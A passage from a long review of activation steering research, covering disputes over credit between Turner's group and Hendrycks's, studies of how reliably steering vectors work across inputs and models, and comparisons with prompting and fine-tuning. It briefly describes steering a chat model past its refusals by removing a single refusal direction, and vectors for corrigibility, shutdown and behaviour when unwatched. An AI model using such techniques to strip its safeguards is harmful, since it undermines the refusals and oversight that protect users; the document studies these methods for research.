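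Davidad (David Dalrymple) answered the technical part, saying he considered ActAdd orders of magnitude more efficient than task arithmetic because it needs no fine-tuning. Hendrycks asked whether the greater efficiency meant worse performance, and Davidad agreed that it would be sensible to compare the two methods directly, for instance at reducing toxicity.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, sided with Hendrycks. In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, he complained that he couldn't tell whether the post was "basically the same" as the task arithmetic paper. He thought a moderator was nitpicking at Hendrycks instead of addressing his point, and that responses like this had led other experts to stop raising such objections. Turner replied that the two methods were very different, since task arithmetic changes weights and activation addition changes activations. He also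 defended Habryka, whose correction had improved Hendrycks's understanding of the post.

### Is averaging the same as a step of training?

Steinhardt then praised the post as far more thorough than most on LessWrong, but saw activation addition as one more variation on a familiar idea. Researchers can find a direction by learning or by averaging, and apply it to weights or activations in language or vision models. In his experience, an idea that works for weights usually works for activations too. He also wrote that averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent", which would make activation addition's lack of optimisation a minor difference.

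For a linear probe, he is right. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an activation vector x came from "Love" or "Hate". It has a list of weights w and gives "Love" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

Training starts with all weights at zero, so p is 0.5 for every input. One gradient step raises the log-probability of the correct labels by moving w along the "Love" activations a and away from the "Hate" activations b:

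w = η × 0.5 × (a − b)

where η is the step size. If a is (3, 1) and b is (1, 2), a step size of 2 gives w = (2, −1), which is exactly a − b, the ActAdd vector. With many examples in each class, the same step gives the difference between the two averages.

The resemblance ends after this step, because further steps would turn w in other directions. Greenblatt later suspected that a fully trained classifier might steer worse than a simple difference. This step also differs from what Subramani's group did. Their gradient runs backwards through GPT-2 from the sentence they want it to write, while the probe's gradient doesn't involve the model's output. The comparison therefore fits Nanda's Othello probes better than Subramani's work, which the post names as its closest predecessor.

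Turner's group also had a scientific reason to care whether a vector was found by optimisation. An optimiser searches until it finds a vector that produces the desired text, so its success is weak evidence of how the model normally represents anything. A vector computed from the difference between two prompts can steer the model only if the model already represents the property roughly linearly, so that adding the vector adds the property. This argument seems sound to me, but it concerns what researchers learn from a successful vector and gives no reason to expect prompt differences to steer better.

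### Which objections did the group answer?

Turner thanked Steinhardt and said that the comment would improve the post and the forthcoming paper. He had already moved the related work from the footnotes to an appendix, removed the confusing break, added subheadings, and written a paragraph describing task arithmetic as a "dual" version of activation addition that requires fine-tuning. He had described the two techniques similarly in the maze post in March, calling them complementary and both useful for alignment, so he already knew about the task arithmetic paper.

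These edits addressed the complaint about presentation, but not the request for experiments. Hendrycks and Steinhardt wanted to know whether changing activations works better than changing weights, and whether a simple difference works as well as fine-tuning, but nobody in the thread reported testing either. Hendrycks pointed out that the task arithmetic paper had compared its vectors with fine-tuning for reducing toxic text, so a benchmark was available. Steinhardt's objection to the post's language also went largely unanswered, since the conclusion still calls the method "brand new".

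In another branch of the thread, Kwa preferred activations to weights because the consequences of a future system's reasoning might be far removed from its weights. Dan H replied that a system's tendency to deceive itself might sometimes be easier to find in the weights, because it needn't be active on any particular input, and that he would want both versions of a method. Turner offered an argument for task arithmetic, the rival technique. If people can train a model to be less honest but not more honest, they could subtract the resulting change in weights. He was unsure how much activation addition would achieve. It might allow only "superficial stylistic edits", in which case task arithmetic could matter more, or it might make a model's priorities easy to switch on and off.

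### The disputes of 2024

In April 2024 Hendrycks again asked for a citation, this time for his own group's work. Andy Arditi and colleagues had posted a finding that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. Commenting as Dan H on behalf of Andy Zou, first author of *Representation Engineering*, Hendrycks wrote that a section of that paper "shows exactly this" and that the paper's code included a demonstration of steering a model to bypass its refusals.

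Arditi read this as an accusation that the post duplicated earlier work, and disputed it. He later explained that the sentence asking for a citation appeared in the comment only after he had started replying. He called the request highly reasonable, accepted that his group was at fault for omitting the citation, and added a related-work section.

The participants still disagreed about how much was new. Zou's side said that removing refusals merely required reversing the sign of a direction that induces them. Another researcher, who had published an earlier post on steering models past refusals, had found it easy to reduce refusals but hard to remove them completely, and credited Arditi's group with doing so while damaging the model much less. Reversing a vector's sign doesn't guarantee the opposite effect, as the top-right vector in the maze had shown, so removing refusals needed its own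 experiment.

Turner complained after Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot steered to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. He returned to the maze post to claim credit for having predicted in January 2023 that activation engineering would be important. He also wrote that the maze and GPT-2 work was "under-cited/-credited" in the growing field, and supplied ready-made references for both papers.

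Turner has a fair claim to the prediction, since he recorded it at the time. But he also said he had made it "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors". Subramani and colleagues had done that in 2022, as his group acknowledged in its literature review. His statement is true only of vectors made without optimisation, and even then Geva's work may be an exception. Turner offered no citation counts to support the complaint that others were neglecting the work.

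### What posting on a forum did to the credit

Davidad pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion were already combining weights in October 2022, two months before the task arithmetic paper. Dan H answered that academics usually date an idea from the first full-length paper on the preprint server arXiv. Otherwise, he argued, people would rush out snippets to claim priority before doing careful work.

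By this rule, ActAdd dates from August 2023 instead of May, which is still before *Representation Engineering*. The maze work's date shifts later by much more, because its paper came seven months after the forum post and slightly after *Representation Engineering*. Someone who goes only by preprints could therefore conclude that the cheese vector came second.

The forum did bring readers. The GPT-2-XL post has 439 points and 98 comments, according to the forum profile of Lisa Thiergart, a member of the group. *ActAdd*, the later forum post announcing the full paper and "a few systematic tests", has 105 points and 3 comments. The announcement of the maze paper has 70 points and no comments. The post with the striking examples got far more attention than the announcements of the papers. However, these scores come from a single community, and academics may not have been reading it. Steinhardt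 wrote elsewhere that he read almost none of the forum's AI posts because most of them didn't explain how they related to previous research.

A formal paper can reach people a forum post doesn't. When Dan H encouraged forum writers to put their best work on arXiv, one of them replied that a paper he had developed from a post was cited 7 times in its first year and 50 times after that. Two of his more recent papers had no recorded citations yet, so a preprint doesn't guarantee an audience. Raymond Arnold, who took part in the GPT-2-XL thread, suggested treating a forum post as a journal submission and the comments as its peer review. That describes what happened to Turner's literature review fairly well, but anyone who read only the first version would have missed the corrections.

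Hendrycks later proposed, as a compromise, that researchers could post updates without a full literature review if they didn't expect anyone to cite them, but that a post with a citation entry should discuss earlier work. The GPT-2-XL post had both a citation entry and a literature review, so it met this standard, at least after Turner fixed the formatting.

The term "steering vector" was already in the title of the 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues. Turner's group first called its technique "algebraic value editing", then settled on "activation addition" and coined "activation engineering" for the wider family of methods. Hendrycks's group chose "representation engineering" because its members count both weights and activations as representations, and Dan H noted that many of the best-performing methods change the weights.

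Turner's group probably deserves most credit for making the technique popular among alignment researchers. One reader who looked back on the GPT-2-XL post remembered getting excited about steering and thought the post had directly or indirectly influenced much later work. During the original discussion, others were trying the technique in Llama and in agents that move around simple grids. Turner also helped develop contrastive activation addition, which applied the method to Llama 2.

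## How reliable are steering vectors across inputs and behaviours?

Rimsky and colleagues judged their Llama 2 vectors mainly by averages over 50 test questions, and Turner's group judged its GPT-2-XL vectors mainly by reading completions. Neither approach shows how often a vector fails on individual inputs, whether by having no effect, pushing the model's behaviour the wrong way, or damaging the text. From 2024, several groups looked for these failures in more behaviours and models.

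### Steerability as a slope

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested CAA on 40 datasets of two-choice questions. Most come from Anthropic's collection of evaluations written by language models and cover political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes to power and shutdown. The researchers used 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

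For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. They used logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

logit difference = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

They measured the logit difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, called the steerability, is the change in logit difference per unit of coefficient. A slope near zero means the vector has little or no effect on that question. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely, and the question is called an anti-steerable input.

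The steerability of a whole dataset is the slope for the averaged logit differences, which equals the average of the individual slopes. This average can look healthy while many inputs move the wrong way. Suppose that each unit of a vector raises the logit difference by 1 because of the behaviour, but also favours the letter B by 1.5. In five of ten questions the matching answer is (B), and in the other five it is (A). With only three coefficients, the logit differences are:

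| | −1 | 0 | +1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions with matching answer (B) | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Five questions with matching answer (A) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average of all ten | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Half of the inputs are anti-steerable, yet the average slope is 1. Converted to probabilities, the averages for the matching answer are 0.43 with the vector subtracted, 0.62 without steering and 0.73 with the vector added. These averages would fit among the results for Rimsky and colleagues' successful vectors.

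### How many inputs move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues found anti-steerable inputs, meaning inputs with negative slopes, for every behaviour they tested. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes formed a single broad peak on the positive side for a corrigibility dataset, but two separate clusters for a dataset about preferring short-term rewards. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was below zero.

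Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, comparing the logit difference with the vector (a coefficient of 1) and without it (a coefficient of 0). Adding the vector lowered the logit difference for about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

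An input counts as anti-steerable even if the vector lowers the logit difference only slightly and the model's answer stays the same. A vector that shifted the logits at random would make about 50% of inputs anti-steerable, so in the worst datasets the vector may have no consistent effect on the anti-steerable inputs, rather than reliably reversing them. In Tan and colleagues' two-cluster datasets, however, the vector has a clear effect in each cluster, and these effects partly cancel in the average.

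Oddly, adding the short-term reward vector to Llama 2 barely changed the average probability of the matching answer in Rimsky and colleagues' multiple-choice test. The vector may have raised the probability on some questions and lowered it on others, but nobody has published results for each of the 50 questions.

### The letter and the word "Yes"

Tan and colleagues grouped the questions by how the matching answer appeared, to find out what separates the two kinds of input. The answer was labelled (A) or (B), and in the persona datasets, where the model says whether it would make a given statement, it also read "Yes" or "No". They had balanced these combinations in the training questions. If the vector represented only the behaviour, the groups should have had equal slopes.

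The slopes differed greatly between inputs. Vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". The letter of the matching answer also mattered, but which letter worked better depended on the dataset. The corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and a vector for knowing that one is a language model worked better when it was A. These two factors explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

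Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from the well-known tendency of some models to choose one letter more often. A model that tends to choose B starts with a higher logit for B, which raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Correcting for that tendency would therefore not remove steerability bias.

Balancing the letters didn't remove the bias either. Balancing completely cancels the difference between A and B only if that difference is the same for matching and non-matching answers. Later layers may also respond more strongly to the vector in one context than in the other. Tan and colleagues don't establish which of these happens. GPT-2-XL's vectors don't have this problem, because their contrast pairs contain no answer letters. But each vector comes from a single pair of prompts, so there is no averaging to reduce the pair's many other accidental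 features.

### Which behaviours suit a single vector

Braun and colleagues asked whether training activations can be used to predict how well a steering vector will work. Their first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the finished steering vector and the activation difference for each training question.

Two datasets can have the same steering vector but very different agreement. Suppose one has the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both average to (2, 0), but the cosine between each difference and that average is 0.89 in the first dataset and 0.55 in the second. The vector doesn't describe either of the second dataset's questions well.

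The second measure tells how well the steering direction separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. The researchers projected all the activations onto the line through the two class averages and computed the discriminability index:

d′ = distance between the two means / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are at −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. For bell-shaped distributions, an activation with the behaviour would then have a lower value than one without it in about 24% of random pairs.

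Both measures predicted larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs across the 36 datasets. In the least steerable datasets, some training differences were nearly at right angles to the vector. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), covers the same experiments in more detail. Braun also tried lines found by two standard classifiers, to check whether the poor separation was specific to the line between the averages. He concludes that vectors fail when no single direction approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

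That is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is a correlation among datasets in one model. Poor agreement could also come from badly written questions that mix several behaviours, each of which the model might represent along a good direction. Users also can't tell from the measures which inputs within a dataset the vector will steer the wrong way. The measures are still useful because anyone who has made a CAA vector already has the activations needed to compute them.

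The agreement measure also helps explain GPT-2-XL's sensitivity to wording. When the differences for one behaviour point in very different directions, a vector from any single pair may be far from their average. "Anger" minus "Calm" and " anger" minus "calm" could be two such pairs, though Braun and colleagues didn't test GPT-2-XL or single-word pairs.

### Changed prompts

A developer would want to make a vector once and use it with many system prompts and users. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions the same and adding a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. For a dataset about not being watched, for example, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite.

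In one test, a vector made with ordinary prompts was applied where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In another, a vector made with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour was applied where the user asked for the opposite. The rank correlation between the datasets' steerability with unchanged and with changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means identical rankings. Behaviours that steer well with the original prompts therefore usually steer well with others, but the vectors had weaker effects on average after the change, especially in Qwen.

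To measure the loss, they calculated relative steerability, which is the transferred vector's steerability divided by that of a vector made with the new prompts. If the first had a slope of 1.2 and the second 1.5, the relative steerability would be 0.8. It tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between relative steerability and the difference in behaviour. This is inconvenient, since people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do. In the list of added sentences, the "encouraging" sentence for the dataset about believing that AI is not an existential threat states the opposite belief, apparently by mistake.

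Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The datasets' steerability rankings in Llama and Qwen had a correlation of 0.769 with unchanged prompts and 0.586 with changed ones. In further tests with unchanged prompts, the behaviours' rankings were also similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. A behaviour that is hard to steer with CAA in Llama 2 will therefore probably be hard to steer in other chat models too.

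### From answer letters to ordinary text

All of these tests used two-choice questions. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, show that this format can be misleading. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with the published corrigibility vector and asked it to accept a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when given options (A) and (B), but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

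Pres and colleagues want evaluations to use open-ended text, take account of the probabilities behind the chosen words, allow comparison between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. An example with the short-term reward vector shows why the probabilities matter. The model was continuing a sentence about choosing a new car, in which the "latter" option was to wait a year. With the vector, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, whereas without it "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words. The sampled text chose "latter", which made steering look as if it had failed, but another random draw could easily have given the opposite answer.

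For their own test they took 50 of Rimsky and colleagues' open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write a continuation that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. They measured how steering at layer 13 with a coefficient of 2 changed the log-likelihood of each continuation, after rescaling the values so that behaviours could be compared. The following results cover the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model was furthest from the desired preference. A positive number always means a change in the intended direction:

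| Vector | Rise for matching continuations | Fall for opposite continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, for short-term rewards | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA, for hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, for sycophancy, scored on truthful and false text | 0.01 | 0.01 |

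The corrigibility vector made the opposite continuations less likely without making the matching ones more likely, while the short-term reward vector made both kinds less likely. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect on the preference between true and false statements, which adds to the doubts about Rimsky's early claim that flattery and popular falsehoods share a cause inside the model.

The short-term reward result differs from that of Rimsky and colleagues, who found a large effect on free-form answers, possibly because the two tests measure different things. Rimsky and colleagues scored what the steered model wrote, while Pres and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to text written by GPT-4. A steered Llama might express impatience in its own words and still assign a low probability to GPT-4's wording, a limitation that Pres and colleagues acknowledge. Their result lowers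 confidence in the size of the free-form effects but doesn't refute them.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested steering vectors on questions less like the ones used to make them. They made vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from Anthropic's evaluations, for targets such as personality traits, political bias, honesty and power-seeking. The vectors worked at moderate strengths on held-out questions from the same evaluations. The researchers then wrote 540 new questions in the style of real users, 60 for each of nine behaviours. Half offered a choice between two courses of action, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. An unsteered Llama 3 70B rated the answers for the target behaviour and for coherence.

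On the new questions, neither model showed a clear effect at any steering strength, with at most a slight upward trend between −2 and +2. Vectors from single pairs of descriptions, which Hao and colleagues label ActAdd, did no better. They had worked poorly on the multiple-choice questions too, although somewhat better in the 70B model than in the 8B one.

If this result holds generally, CAA's success with free-form answers owed much to the familiar subjects of the test questions. However, the study may understate what steering can do, because its main plots average over all nine behaviours and could hide a few strong vectors among weak ones. Tan and colleagues had already pointed out this problem. The "ActAdd" vectors also don't replicate the GPT-2-XL work, since they contrast whole sentences about strategy and authority, use only the last token's activations, and target behaviours much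 more abstract than weddings.

### Many models

Most steering papers report on one or two models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test ActAdd or CAA. Its methods included function vectors, which add a summary of a task made from selected attention heads, and task vectors, which replace the activations at one layer with those from a prompt that contains examples of the task. These task vectors are unrelated to the differences between weights that go by the same name.

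Both methods should let a model do a task without examples in its prompt. The researchers tried eleven tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, and compared the result with the same model's accuracy when it saw five examples. They searched every layer for the best place to intervene. These are the percentages of model and task combinations that reached a given share of the five-example accuracy:

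| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The researchers varied the number of attention heads from 2 to 1,024 and the coefficient from 0.5 to 64, and always kept the best score. They intended the figures to be optimistic, but a quarter of the combinations still stayed below half of the normal accuracy. Some models didn't respond to steering at any layer, and differences in size, vocabulary or type of attention did not explain which ones.

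They also tested DoLa, which favours factual answers by comparing the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer, without adding a vector. It raised Llama 1 7B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 0.26 to 0.32. Most of the nine other models did not improve, and Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

This variation between models seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that the behaviour matters more than the model. But the studies used different methods and addressed different questions. Behaviours can have a similar ranking of steerability in two models even if one model responds much more strongly overall, and Tan and colleagues compared only four models, all trained for chat. The variation is a reason not to assume that results from GPT-2-XL hold for other models. Three of the five contrast pairs that Turner and colleagues carried over to Llama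 1 failed there, and Da Silva and colleagues warn about exciting results that researchers share in blog posts with little formal evaluation. However, translation from English into another language was difficult to steer across many models, and Turner and colleagues had also found it difficult when searching for a French vector.

### Damage to the text

A vector can also produce the intended change while making the rest of the model's output worse. In Hao and colleagues' tests on familiar questions, raising the coefficient increased the behaviour up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in the 70B model. Above those values the models began to break down, and past 10 they wrote gibberish.

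GPT-2-XL stayed fluent at much larger coefficients, but these aren't comparable with CAA's because Turner's group changed only a few positions at the start of the prompt. CAA changes every position from which the model generates text, so there are no later unmodified positions over which the damage could fade.

Hao and colleagues measured the effect on knowledge with MMLU, using a coefficient of 2 and vectors made from different numbers of examples. The figures are average percentage changes relative to the unsteered model:

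| Examples behind the vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −8.9 | −4.8 | +3.2 | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −31.6 | −17.3 | −9.0 | −13.8 | −7.4 | −8.4 |

Vectors from a single example did by far the most damage, which is good evidence for CAA's use of averages. The table also contradicts the paper's claim that larger models resist such damage better, because the 70B model lost more at every sample size. The paper bases that claim on coherence, which fell more slowly in the 70B model's free-form answers. Perhaps the larger model keeps writing coherent sentences while it loses access to facts, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

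Hao and colleagues collected the unsteered 8B model's answers to questions about various behaviours and measured the steered model's perplexity on them. Perplexity rose on almost all topics, even with a coefficient of 1. Some rise is intended, since a model steered towards power-seeking should assign lower probability to its old answers about power, but a rise on unrelated topics is a side effect.

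### Attempts at repair

Choosing a different layer did not make steering work for the behaviours where it had failed. Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search on the worst datasets, in case layer 13 or 21 was wrong for these, and found that the best layer was the same for nearly all of them.

Better training prompts didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of producing the activations, including CAA's appended answer letters, instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and combinations of these. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. The share of anti-steerable inputs stayed between 29% and 43%. The vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Several directions can therefore steer a behaviour about equally well, so it is risky to call any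 one of them *the* corrigibility direction.

Computing a steering vector from more examples helps up to a point. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 questions. In most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 questions and 0.95 with 150, and vectors for the more steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer questions. The small samples came from the same 500 questions, so the similarities are slightly higher than they would be with fresh ones. Hao and colleagues saw little improvement in steering beyond about 80 to 100 examples. Rimsky and colleagues used at least 290 for each behaviour, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain their weaker results.

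When Da Silva and colleagues searched over settings, the share of function-vector combinations that reached 90% of normal accuracy rose from 20% to 52%, the largest measured gain. But they chose the best settings using the same scores they reported, and a user would have to repeat the search for every model and task.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, propose changing far fewer numbers. They argue that a steering vector moves helpful and harmful entries together. Their method, AUSteer, looks at each entry of the activations separately and counts how often it is higher for the good example than for the bad one across many contrast pairs. It then picks at most 100 entries for which the answer is most consistent, and scales them instead of adding a constant:

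new activation = old activation × (1 + γ)

Here γ is larger for more consistent entries and negative for entries usually lower in the good examples. The change therefore depends on the input, unlike the change CAA makes.

To motivate the method, the researchers steered one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 71.6% with inference-time intervention and 73.7% with SADI, a newer method that also adapts to the input. Changing a single entry of the head raised accuracy to 74.5%, and changing four helpful entries together raised it further. The single-entry result is probably slightly inflated, because it was the best of 32 entries sampled from the head's 128. They report that the full method also outperformed earlier ones on reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing.

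We can't tell from a gain of four percentage points in accuracy whether fewer inputs moved the wrong way. The scaling rule could itself move some inputs the wrong way. Suppose an entry is usually higher in good examples and γ is 0.5. An activation of 2 rises to 3, as intended, but an activation of −2 falls to −3.

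## Do steering vectors do better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Turner's group published its GPT-2-XL results in May 2023 and listed several advantages that steering might have over fine-tuning and prompting. A user could make a vector within minutes, without a training run. The vector would not use any of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. A user could adjust the vector's strength continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. Steering might also change properties that neither prompts nor training can change.

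The group's last and most ambitious hope was that people might quickly make a model kinder by adding a "be nice" vector with a coefficient of 3, but it allowed that the method might only produce "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". Even in the best case, it didn't expect vectors to replace training, because a vector can only activate what the weights already contain. Turner thought a vector could strongly activate a trait like helpfulness if the network had circuitry for it, if some direction in the activations engaged that circuitry without disrupting much else, and if two prompts differed mainly along that direction. He thought the hard part was finding those prompts.

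The post also describes a test that Tristan Hume suggested. A researcher would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, check that it does so, and then add an "I can't keep secrets" vector to see whether the model reveals the secret in many different situations. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could make this work within eight months. The main comparisons since then have been simpler, such as testing whether a vector is better than a prompt at making a model bring up a subject.

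### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering to prompting and fine-tuning in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models. They steered at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders had found in these models.

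For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses. The researchers used these examples to make vectors and to fine-tune the models. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write an instruction about the concept and put it before each request. They gave the models ten everyday requests per concept. They tried each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on five requests, and measured performance on the other five.

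A language model judged how well each response included the concept, how well it answered the request, and how fluent it was. Each score was 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is also 0, as when a model talks about the bridge but ignores the user's question.

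These are the average scores for most of the methods:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | not run | 0.676 (smaller model only) |
| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
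| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The difference in means, taken here between responses with and without the concept, is the method closest to CAA. It scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The autoencoder features scored even lower, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the automatic descriptions of what each feature represents.

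ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, also adds a single vector, w, but finds it by training. The method first uses w to detect the concept. At each token, it multiplies the activations by the entries of w, adds up the products, and sets negative totals to zero. It then averages the highest totals, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to the activations. Training adjusts w to make the responses with the concept more likely, while a penalty keeps the other totals small. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting. In the larger model it fell far behind, mainly because prompting improved so much.

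The comparison favored vectors in one way, because each could use the best of 14 strengths while the prompt was tried only once. But it may have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the difference probably also includes unrelated differences between the two models' writing. White's smile vector picked up gender in a similar way. Better-matched responses might have raised the score, but the gap was very large.

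These results are evidence against the hope that vectors give better control than prompts for making a chat model bring up a subject. The wedding vector had beaten only the single prepended word " weddings", not a proper instruction. The benchmark is less informative about traits such as sycophancy, because the list of descriptions favours particular words over abstract ideas.

### How many examples does each method need?

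A vector could still be useful if it needed fewer examples than fine-tuning. Turner and Greenblatt argued about this in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Greenblatt asked how Turner knew that fine-tuning couldn't reduce sycophancy as much as Rimsky's vector had. He guessed that Meta had never trained against obvious sycophancy.

Greenblatt first expected the vector to need about as many examples as ordinary training. He soon withdrew this prediction because Rimsky had used contrast pairs, and methods generally need fewer examples when the examples are paired. Turner replied with results from Liu and colleagues, in which vectors needed fewer examples than prompting or fine-tuning, even when the good and bad examples weren't matched. Pairing therefore couldn't be the whole explanation.

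After seeing these results, Greenblatt changed his mind and accepted that activation addition sometimes gets more out of a few examples than LoRA does, provided that the researchers had set up the fine-tuning properly. But he suspected that a better training method could get the same advantage, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, or generating many variations of the few available examples.

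Greenblatt also objected that Rimsky and colleagues had fine-tuned their model only on answer letters, when anyone who wants less sycophantic free-form answers would normally train on free-form answers. He would have been surprised if a vector added anything to a model trained on plenty of good demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

In a related thread, a defender of steering vectors predicted that they would become best practice because their benefits add to those of prompting and fine-tuning. A critic asked what exactly the vectors would improve, arguing that a new method can beat well-run RLHF only if RLHF fails to find the best behaviour or the people rating the answers make mistakes. Needing fewer examples would help with both problems, since a company could then afford more careful ratings.

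Greenblatt thought that learning from very few examples mattered for safety mainly when a company had caught its AI doing something egregiously bad, had only a handful of recorded cases, and needed to correct the model before using it again. Commercial developers have less reason to prepare for this, so he thought safety researchers might usefully work on it.

### Steering Gemini

While working at Google DeepMind, Turner later tested vectors on Gemini 1.5, a commercial model. He and Mark Kurzeja reported the largely negative result in 2025. Early tests suggested that CAA, which had done well on Gemini 1.0, did not carry over to 1.5, so the team trained its vectors with BiDPO, a variant of DPO. BiDPO adjusts a vector so that adding it makes the desired answer more likely and subtracting it makes the opposite answer more likely.

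The team mainly used TruthfulQA, with 256 of its questions for training. Partway through the project, Google updated Gemini 1.5. The multiple-choice scores before and after the update were:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No steering or examples | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained vector | About 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | About 92% | At least 95% |

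The vector worked about equally well in both versions, but the second version learned far more from examples in its prompt. A developer who tested only the first version would have concluded that vectors were much better than prompting. The team later realised that the first version was unusually poor at using examples.

The other encouraging results disappeared too. Adding the vector to a model fine-tuned with LoRA raised its score by another 1.5 points in the first version, with a standard error of 1.7, but didn't improve it in the second. An apparent gain on another dataset, about recognising made-up answers, came from a labelling error that had reversed all the correct answers. A Google team that had strongly preferred steered answers from the first version now strongly preferred answers from a model with a system prompt.

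The project also tested training vectors on very little data. In the first version, a single training step on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by more than ten points. In the second version, training on one question no longer produced a statistically significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 questions. The advantage Greenblatt conceded therefore depends on the model.

Turner wrote that Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted this outcome better than his own views. He still thought steering had targeted uses, but didn't think it was generally better than the alternatives. The experiments don't settle whether vectors can make a model more truthful, because the team came to regard the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA as a poor dataset. The vectors may have led Gemini to spot patterns in the questions. Prompting and LoRA could have benefited from the same patterns, so the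 comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

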